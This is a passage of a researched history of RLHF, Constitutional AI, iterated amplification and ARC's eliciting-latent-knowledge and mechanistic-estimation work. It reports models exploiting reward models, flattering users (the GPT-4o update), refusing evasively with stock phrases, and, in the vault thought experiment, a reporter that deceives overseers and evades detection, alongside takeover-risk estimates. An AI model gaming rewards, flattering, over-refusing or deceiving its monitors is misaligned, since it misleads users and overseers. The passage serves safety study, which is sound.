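π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write summary y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely, the penalty is β × log 20, or about 3β. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of summary every time. It also keeps the model close to the sort of text that the reward model learned to judge.

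Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths to vary how much each was optimised. Labellers liked the summaries more after a little optimisation but less after a lot, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. At the extreme, higher scores went with worse summaries. The reward model only estimates what people want, so a model optimised hard enough against it will exploit the errors in that estimate.

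In the main result, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that was trained on human feedback beat a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the larger model's. The feedback models also did well on news articles, although they were trained only on Reddit posts.

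Some of that advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their score by about 5 percentage points. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that the team couldn't afford to test how well the model would have done if the labellers had spent that time writing good summaries for it to copy.

Much of the work was managing the labellers. In OpenAI's previous attempt, labellers had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the team trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their choices. The labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

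### What became of the Reflection team

The summarisation paper names the seven members of the team, so it later became evidence in an argument about the split. It also lists Alec Radford and Dario Amodei as authors, but they were not on the team.

| Member | What followed |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano (team lead) | Left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center; now on the OpenAI Foundation's board |
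| Jeffrey Wu | Co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and managed interpretability researchers; had left OpenAI by August 2024 |
| Long Ouyang | First author of the InstructGPT paper; at OpenAI in March 2022 |
| Ryan Lowe | Joint leader of the InstructGPT team; at OpenAI in March 2022 |
| Chelsea Voss | Also worked on circuits; at OpenAI in March 2021 |
| Nisan Stiennon | Not an author of the InstructGPT paper |
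| Daniel Ziegler | Not an author of the InstructGPT paper |

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022), Jacob Hilton used the list to rebut the claim that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Hilton worked at OpenAI, and Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of the post. Hilton wrote that four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic, but didn't name the four. Ouyang, Wu and Lowe were at OpenAI that spring, so if all three were still there in August, the fourth was Stiennon, Ziegler or Voss.

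Several readers objected that the count was accurate but misleading. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Hilton posted it, replied that many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but had taken engineering and other jobs. As Habryka understood it, this group strongly disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, and Amodei took a substantial number of engineers and researchers to Anthropic.

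Howie Lempel supported the objection with a list of names. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's safety team before his promotion, and Daniela Amodei had overseen safety and policy. Tom Henighan had been on the technical safety staff, and Sam McCandlish had apparently been a fellow on the safety team. Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez had all come from policy. Hilton's count also left out interpretability, and therefore Olah. Lempel relied partly on LinkedIn and warned readers not to conclude too much from the list. He also pointed out that OpenAI had since hired others who cared about alignment, including Leike.

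Hilton and the critics were mostly answering different questions. The count is good evidence that OpenAI could still do research on human feedback, but it reveals little about how many of the remaining senior people would argue for safety when it conflicted with other priorities. Lempel's list is more informative about that.

In December 2023, Hilton wrote that the main regret about *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* was mentioning the Anthropic split at all, because the post couldn't do justice to it. Hilton had wanted to explain that OpenAI still had the capacity for alignment research, and could have done so without mentioning Anthropic. In March 2026, Hilton added a note to the post that many of its claims were no longer true, and warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders tended to make misleading statements.

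The count was out of date well before then. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) lists Wu among the safety researchers who had recently left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and critic of the company, told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

After the split, the renamed Alignment team applied the summarisation method to almost any task a customer might request. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is not the same as doing what a user wants. OpenAI released the team's solution, InstructGPT, in January 2022 and described it that March in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

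The team hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted harmful text in a screening test. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers. Ranking nine answers takes much less time than making 36 separate comparisons, but produces the same 36 pairs for training the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT.

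Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French and reading comprehension. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. The team reduced it by continuing to train the model on ordinary text at the same time:

objective = average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(text)

R is the reward with the drift penalty already subtracted, and γ sets how much weight the ordinary text gets.

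Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred it 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias.

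To check whether these preferences were peculiar to the people who trained the model, Ouyang and colleagues asked a separate group of labellers, who preferred InstructGPT about as often. The researchers still described the model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

The InstructGPT team also left the hard problem of how to handle harmful requests for later. Its instructions for the training data prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something harmful. The final evaluations prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, because the team really cared about those. InstructGPT was therefore not trained to refuse harmful requests as people now expect chatbots to.

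Christiano and Askell co-wrote the paper, and both did their work on it before leaving OpenAI. Leike and Lowe led the team. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way but with conversations added to the data. The method, which OpenAI had first tried on simulated robots and games, was central to its best-known product within two years of the split.

### Anthropic's first assistants

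Anthropic began with a simpler method, prompting. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues tested how much a good prompt could achieve without further training. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before every request so that the model would continue in the same style. The model often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. OpenAI's team adopted "helpful, honest and harmless" as its description of alignment in the InstructGPT paper.

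The prompt took up more than half the text that the models could read at once. The researchers removed the need for it with a technique they called context distillation, training a model without the prompt to give the same next-word probabilities as a model with it. The prompt made small models worse at other tasks but had little effect on the performance of large ones.

Askell and colleagues expected prompts to have limits, because a model that imitates an imagined assistant may also repeat claims that aren't true of itself, such as that it can book a flight. They therefore compared imitation with learning from preferences. Learning from preferences worked much better than imitation when answers could be ranked by quality, as with summaries, but it made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes a test or fails it. They also found that reward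 models needed less human data if they were first trained on public judgements, such as votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

Reinforcement learning came next, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. One group asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, while the other tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The first round of data had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

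For about five weeks, the team also retrained its models roughly once a week and gave the new versions to the crowdworkers. This addresses the weakness in the summarisation work. As a model improves, it writes answers unlike any that the reward model has scored, so fresh comparisons help the reward model score them accurately. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models.

Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. To see when the assistant started to exploit its reward model, they optimised it against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first was higher. They also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the assistant's drift from the original model.

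Training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse at standard language tests, but larger ones slightly better when the prompt contained no examples. This strengthened the case for companies to use the method, since they would give up little by training their models to behave well.

The reward model could still be badly wrong. Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about American presidential elections. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other was long and confident but got basic facts wrong, including the number of electors. The reward model gave the second a much higher score. The crowdworkers knew that lying wasn't helpful, but the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often chose answers with web links that didn't work.

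The harmlessness data caused a different problem. Because crowdworkers chose the worse reply at each turn, the conversations contained many examples of bad behaviour but few of handling a difficult request well. The trained assistant tended to refuse with a stock phrase, and one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

### Constitutional AI

To make its models less evasive, Anthropic stopped asking people which replies were harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model judge this instead, using a short list of written principles they called a constitution. They published the method in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

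The training has two stages. In the first, a model corrects its own answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request for something harmful, such as help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It often agrees.
2. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer according to one of 16 principles, picked at random. It might reply that using someone else's wifi without permission invades their privacy.
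3. They ask it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism, and repeat the process with other principles, four times in all.
4. They train a fresh model to produce the rewritten answers.

The second stage is RLHF with one change. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model, the feedback model, reads both along with a principle and answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful. The researchers use its probabilities for the two options as the label. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 0.75 and answer B 0.25. The loss for the reward model is then:

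loss = −0.75 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.25 log σ(r_B − r_A)

For a 75 per cent preference for A over B, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1.1 points more than B. For a single human choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In the experiments, labels based on probabilities worked much better than labels that simply named a winner.

The feedback model could also write out its reasoning before it chose. This improved its choices but almost always pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

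A model replaced people only in choosing between more and less harmful answers. People wrote the principles and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful requests, and supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences.

| Project | Largest model trained with reinforcement learning | Human judgements | Treatment of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
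| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 6.7 billion parameters | About 64,000 comparisons | Not a subject of the training |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 175 billion | 13,000 prompts with written answers, 33,000 with rankings | Helpfulness came first |
| Helpful and harmless assistant, 2022 | 52 billion | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmlessness | People chose the more harmful reply |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | 52 billion | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | A model made 182,831 comparisons |

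Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than the earlier one at a similar level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older assistant had been trained on the judgments of people who had simply picked out the more harmful reply. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to human labellers.

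With too much training, the assistant became harsh, or most of its answers to harmful requests included phrases telling users they were valued. As in the summarisation work, the model had learned to overdo what its reward model scored highly. The written criticisms also mattered less than the method's description suggests. They were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when asked to rewrite their answers without criticising them first.

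The strongest argument for Constitutional AI is that anyone can read its 16 principles and object to one of them, whereas nobody can summarise what a model has learned from tens of thousands of private human choices. Changing a principle also doesn't require a new round of labelling. But the principles don't determine how the feedback model applies them, and Bai and colleagues conceded that automating these decisions could make them harder to see.

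### Why this research continued

The human-feedback research probably continued partly because most of the team stayed long enough to carry it on. At least three of its seven members worked on InstructGPT, and Leike replaced Christiano almost immediately. But this can't be the whole explanation, because much of Olah's team also stayed at OpenAI, and most of that team's research stopped anyway.

In August 2022, OpenAI called reinforcement learning from human feedback its main technique for aligning the language models it had released, and reported that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the original models. The training had taken less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Because the technique improved OpenAI's products at little expense, the company was unlikely to abandon it, whoever had left. Explaining the curve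 detectors in an old image model had no comparable commercial benefit.

Expertise in human feedback was also spread widely before the split, so no single departure could have ended the research. Christiano had five co-authors on the 2017 paper that introduced the method to OpenAI's robots and games: Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. By early 2021, Christiano was at his own non-profit, Brown and Amodei were at Anthropic, Leike was at OpenAI, and Legg was at DeepMind. DeepMind used human feedback for its chatbot Sparrow the following year. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless paper has 31 authors. At least eleven had come from OpenAI, but none from the Reflection team.

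OpenAI continued to train its models with feedback through later departures as well. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, followed in August. By February 2025 he had moved to Murati's new company, according to Fortune (2025).

Critics dispute whether any of this counts as alignment research surviving. One commenter under Hilton's post argued that RLHF selects for models that hide their problems, since models aren't penalized for faults that labellers don't notice. OpenAI accepted part of the criticism in its 2022 plan. It warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear, and said that RLHF probably wouldn't be enough to align AGI. Christiano told TIME that he saw RLHF as a very early and natural step towards a solution. The surviving work therefore depends on people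 being able to judge a model's answers. OpenAI's main research on what to do when they can't was more vulnerable to Christiano's departure.

### Human and AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, OpenAI was combining many kinds of feedback. That April it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it withdrew the update within days. In May, explaining the mistake, OpenAI said that it first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. One of the new rewards in the update came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users had replaced some of the 40 screened contractors as judges, and many users seem to have preferred answers that agreed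 with them.

Some questions are poorly suited to either kind of judge. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy team, spent much of 2025 leading research on how a model should respond to a user who is becoming emotionally dependent on it. Such a user may rate the most harmful reply highest. Vallone then moved to Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

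Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, but the version it published in January 2026 replaced the list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. It kept firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. The 2022 researchers had picked their 16 principles in what they called an ad hoc way, and a feedback model could apply each one without being given the reason for it. Explanations give a model more guidance when a request fits none of the rules, but they also leave more to its judgement.

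## Iterated amplification and Paul Christiano's move to theory

Iterated amplification was Christiano's main proposal for training models on tasks too hard for people to judge, and many of the plans collected in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) relied on it. After Christiano left OpenAI, his old team published one more large amplification experiment in September 2021, while his new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), worked on different problems.

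### How a model learns from a team of its own copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A model trained to copy people's judgements would copy their mistakes, while training one on how real systems turned out would mean waiting about ten years for each result.

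Their solution was to let the person use the model during its own training. The person, H, splits a question into parts and gives each part to a copy of the model, X. H then combines the answers:

A = H(Q; X(Q₁), …, X(Q_k))

A human, H, splits a question, Q, into parts, Q₁ to Q_k, and uses answers from an AI assistant, X, to reach a final answer, A. H can choose each part after seeing the answers to earlier ones. X is then trained to give the answer A to Q by itself. This makes X a better assistant, so H and several copies of X can answer harder questions, and X learns from those answers too.

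A person can't answer millions of questions, so the researchers also train a second model, H′, to imitate what H does. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and a program records every subquestion and answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict how H splits questions and combines answers.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

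One task in the 2018 paper can be illustrated with five numbered boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open. Box 1 leads to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The task is to find which box you reach from box 1 after four steps. H can look inside single boxes and knows one trick, halving the number of steps.

In the first round, X's answers are useless because it hasn't learned anything yet. But H can answer two-step questions by looking in the boxes. For example, box 1 leads to box 3, which leads to box 5. H answers many questions like this, with different starting points and arrangements of boxes, and X learns to answer two-step questions directly.

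In the second round, H takes the four-step question and asks X a pair of two-step questions, which X has already learned to answer. Two steps from box 1 lead to box 5, and two steps from box 5 lead to box 4. H answers "box 4", and X learns to answer four-step questions directly.

H's work stays about the same in every round, while the number of steps X can handle doubles. In the actual experiment, the model had up to 64 boxes and questions of up to 63 steps, which takes five rounds. Training ran all the levels together instead of in separate rounds.

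Christiano and his co-authors compared the method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero searches ahead for good moves, learns to choose those moves without searching, then searches again from a stronger starting point. Unlike chess, amplification has no outside rule for scoring results, so H's way of combining the answers determines what counts as a good one. In the transport example, H has to decide how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth, and X is supposed to learn that judgement along with the facts.

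### What the 2018 experiments found

The researchers tested the method on five computing problems, using a short program instead of a person as H. The table shows how many times training called the program.

| Task | What the model had to find | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many steps, as with the boxes | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined by other variables | 6,000 |
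| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

The experiments compared amplification with ordinary training, in which the model is given the correct answer to every question. Amplification learned all five tasks without those answers and with at worst a modest slowdown, but it used about twice as much computing power per question.

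Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, but amplification needed only thousands or tens of thousands of calls to H. The difference matters because H would be a person in any real use, and a person's time is expensive. In these experiments, however, the rules for splitting up problems were simple enough to write as a program. Christiano and his co-authors expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and said the experiments did not show whether people could split up interesting real problems.

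### Splitting questions and controlling errors

Amplification assumes that a person with several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something to learn from. Christiano and his co-authors argued that teams of copies should outperform a single copy, since organisations of people often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and rivalries to manage. Copies don't have those problems, and they can also work one after another.

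Some questions may be hard to split into subquestions, though. In a detective novel, a remark in the second chapter may matter only because of something in the last, and a reader who sees only the second chapter has no reason to mention it. The model also has to be trained on every kind of subquestion that might come up, which is easy to arrange for questions about boxes and much harder for questions about transport policy.

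Ought, a research non-profit, studied splitting tasks by using people in place of the model. Each participant worked on a small part of a question without seeing the whole. OpenAI's researchers cited this work in 2021 when they wrote that nobody yet knew how many natural tasks people could split this way.

The method also assumes that errors don't build up. Suppose X answers 99 per cent of two-step box questions correctly. A four-step question needs two correct answers, so H gets about 98 per cent right, and X learns to do the same. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, accuracy falls to 96 per cent at eight steps and 85 per cent at 32:

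0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. H could guard against some errors by returning a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent. On the shortest-path task, it could also compare two possible first steps and keep the better one. Checks like these work best when mistakes are random. If every copy of X makes the same mistake, the answers will agree and H will have no reason to doubt them.

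### Summarising whole books

OpenAI's last large experiment close to amplification was on summarizing novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) described it about eight months after Christiano left. Christiano and Leike managed the team, and the other five authors had all belonged to the Reflection team, so the experiment was the old group's work and doesn't end the gap in amplification publications.

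The models came from the GPT-3 family and could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel. A program therefore cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The program joined these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13 at the lowest level, and the model summarised each group. This was repeated until one summary covered the whole book. To help the model follow the plot, the program also gave it as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

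Training followed the method from the Reddit work, except that labellers wrote the summaries for the model to imitate. To judge a summary of several chapters, labellers read the model's summaries of the smaller sections instead of the chapters. Otherwise they would have had to read entire books, and each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much. This use of the model's summaries is the part of the method closest to amplification, because people relied on the model's earlier work to supervise its later work.

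But a fixed program split every problem into parts, so the experiment tested whether a model could build on its own partial answers and left open whether a person or a model could work out how to divide a difficult question. The parts were also all the same kind of task, which is unusual. A report on climate policy, for example, might need one subquestion about farming and another about international treaties.

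The best model clearly beat one trained only to imitate the labellers' summaries, and it set a record on BookSum, a standard test of book summaries. Its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5 per cent of the books, but more often they left out important details or missed the wider context.

For example, the best human-written summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* follows him from high school in Hawaii through marriage and early politics to the presidency. The model's best summary starts with the 2008 election and then lists events in office, such as the Affordable Care Act and the killing of Osama bin Laden. The imitation model did worse. Its summary introduces someone called Laura, who has cancer, without explaining who she is, and then moves on to Middle East policy.

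Errors did cause trouble in this experiment. The model trained on summaries written by other versions, but in use it worked from its own, which could differ. The problem was worse later in a book and at higher levels of summary. The team didn't measure how serious it was, but generally found that extra training on the lowest level improved the summaries one level up. The tree of summaries made mistakes easier to find, since a person could trace a strange statement back to the passage it came from.

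The experiment is good evidence that models can reduce the work of human supervision, but weaker evidence for amplification's larger promise. Summarising a story is well suited to splitting into parts, yet the final summaries were usually worse than what a person would write. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so there is much less practical need to divide a book this way, but people still need a quick way to check the summary.

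### What survives of amplification

Amplification and recursive reward modelling directly inspired the book experiment, according to its authors. Many current training methods also resemble amplification, but that resemblance is the only evidence that they descend from it.

Amplification and two of Anthropic's methods, context distillation and Constitutional AI, share a loop in which a slow procedure produces better answers than a model can give directly, and training then teaches the model to give those answers without the procedure. In context distillation, the slow procedure is a long prompt. In Constitutional AI, it is a series of criticisms and rewrites. Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones, but neither Anthropic method depends on doing so. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, so people at Anthropic knew the idea, but that doesn't show that either method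 came from it.

Training a model to reason through mathematics problems is closer to AlphaZero than to amplification if a program checks the final answers, because amplification was meant for questions that no program can check. Such training can still resemble amplification, especially when the model learns from its own successful attempts.

Some AI systems now divide a job among several copies of a model, much as H does. This reproduces one step of amplification while the system is running. The full method also requires training the model to do alone what the copies do together, then repeating the process with the improved model.

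### Why Christiano changed approach

Christiano had left OpenAI mainly to return to theory. At ARC, he looked for training methods that would work even in the worst case. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method for training a model and a "breaker" comes up with a plausible situation in which the method would fail. The builder then has to change the proposal, even if nobody has seen the failure happen.

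Amplification is hard to defend under these rules. An experiment can show that a person and a team of models judge today's answers well, but it can't rule out a future model that fools them all. Christiano still had this concern five years later. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control methods typically expect them to fail at some point, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. He also thinks that in his 2016 writing on alignment he underrated scientific understanding and focused too much on inventing new methods.

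ARC's first major problem shows more specifically why better human judgement might not be enough.

### The diamond in the vault

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault fitted with a camera, locks and other equipment. The system considers many plans and predicts what the camera would show after each one. People watch the predicted video and approve a plan if the video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. But some plans are too complicated for people to follow, including one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera.

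To predict this video correctly, the model must in some sense represent that the picture is fake. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's first proposal was to add a part called the reporter, which reads the model's internal state and answers questions. People would train it on simple cases where they were sure what had happened, and hope that it would still answer honestly in harder ones.

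The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator uses what the model has worked out about the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. They answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
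| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief plainly takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters get every answer right. If the people who label the data make even one mistake, the human simulator does better, because it also predicts the mistake.

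Giving these people more time or help from AI systems would let them recognise more fakes. But the human simulator could then learn to predict what people with that help would say, and it would still be wrong whenever the tampering fooled them. ARC concluded that better labels alone were unlikely to solve the problem. This also applies to amplification, which is a way to produce better labels.

ARC also offered prizes for new ideas. One proposal relied on the fact that the human simulator doesn't use most of the model's knowledge, so its answers should vary less than an honest reporter's as the model's internal state changes. Training could reward reporters whose answers varied more. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could get round this by using the model's internal state to pick at random among the situations that a person would consider possible from the video.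 Its answers would then vary without revealing what had happened.

The worst-case method can reject an approach that would work on every model anyone builds, and the diamond example doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator. But a company that can't tell the two reporters apart has little reason to trust either one about a case it can't check.

Christiano and his co-authors hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. They made more progress on understanding the difficulty. Christiano's new approach, described in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to find out why the model normally predicts that a diamond will be visible. If the usual reason is that the diamond is there, a prediction that depends on a fake picture has a different explanation and should raise an alarm.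 An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical claim, and that the idea is mostly on the back burner.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC needed to define an explanation before it could detect an unusual one. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there was a general way to estimate a quantity by reasoning about its structure without a full proof. They called such reasoning a heuristic argument. One common step is to treat two things as independent until someone finds a connection between them. ARC now usually uses the term "mechanistic estimates" to mean much the same thing.

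ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why structure helps. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each has a chance of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that they are independent, the chance of all three is:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this just by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

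ARC's estimators also generalise from tested inputs only when they have found a reason to. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Normally, one would conclude that its average output is close to 1. But an estimator that has found no reason to expect an average other than 0 counts those 100 outputs and still treats the rest as averaging 0. With n-bit inputs, its estimate is only 100/2ⁿ. This seems strange for an ordinary network, but it makes sense for a model that might behave well only during tests, because ARC wants to rely on good behaviour only when it has found the cause.

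In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with a typical squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate in about the same time. The explanation can be as long as the network's list of weights and doesn't have to be human-readable. ARC's research is therefore quite different from Olah's, although both study a network's internal workings.

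In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for one kind of network. These networks have layers of neurons with random weights, and their inputs follow a bell curve. The paper's senior authors were Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had defended OpenAI's remaining alignment research in 2022.

For a single neuron that outputs max(0, z), where z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a formula gives the average output exactly:

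average of max(0, z) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. Deeper layers are harder because their neurons depend on one another and no longer follow exact bell curves. The algorithm therefore tracks averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and more complicated relationships called cumulants. It updates these from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network.

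For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the network's width. The proof covers networks of a fixed depth and a restricted set of neuron types, and requires the target error to be small enough. In tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

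The result on rare events is more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent. That many random runs would usually have found no examples. A developer who could make such estimates for a real model might train it to avoid a disaster that had never happened in testing.

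However, the method's guarantees don't extend to trained models, whose weights aren't random. When the researchers used it to train a small network to copy another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Earlier work on small language models had also been discouraging. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, reports that methods based on a model's internals beat simple sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that only ran the model.

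ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how much is left to do. Some of the networks find the second-largest number in a list. For one with ten parameters, the researchers worked out from the weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts, very close to the measured rate. The largest network they thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters. They seriously tried to understand one with 432 and failed, even though they could explain what several of its neurons did. In June 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

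ARC's eventual plan is to watch a network during training, record new structure as it forms, and use that record to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe. Further training would then reduce the estimate. Most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it operates, so watching the training may be necessary.

The plan also needs a definition of a catastrophe, which no explanation of a network can provide. *Competing with sampling* suggests that a team of GPT-5 copies could investigate a model's outputs and decide which were catastrophic. This closely resembles the person and copies in amplification, but it is not a documented revival of the method. ARC concedes that a smarter model might fool such a team.

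In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the research as two bets. He thinks the first, that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, is very likely to be true. He thinks the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers.

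Christiano thinks ARC's work is worth pursuing even with such a low chance, because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants another approach ready if they do. He estimates that ARC's work could lower the overall risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. These are personal judgements that nobody can yet test. The 432-parameter network is a better near-term test, because ARC has said exactly what would count as success.

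### Christiano's return to OpenAI

ARC also ran practical tests of AI models for a time, through a project called ARC Evals. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, led the project. It became a separate organisation, METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Christiano was an adviser and board member, but he is no longer affiliated with METR, according to its page *Paul Christiano*.

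Christiano later joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He worked there on testing the most advanced models, including for abilities that could affect national security. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director and kept a government post one day a week. Hilton remained vice president of research.

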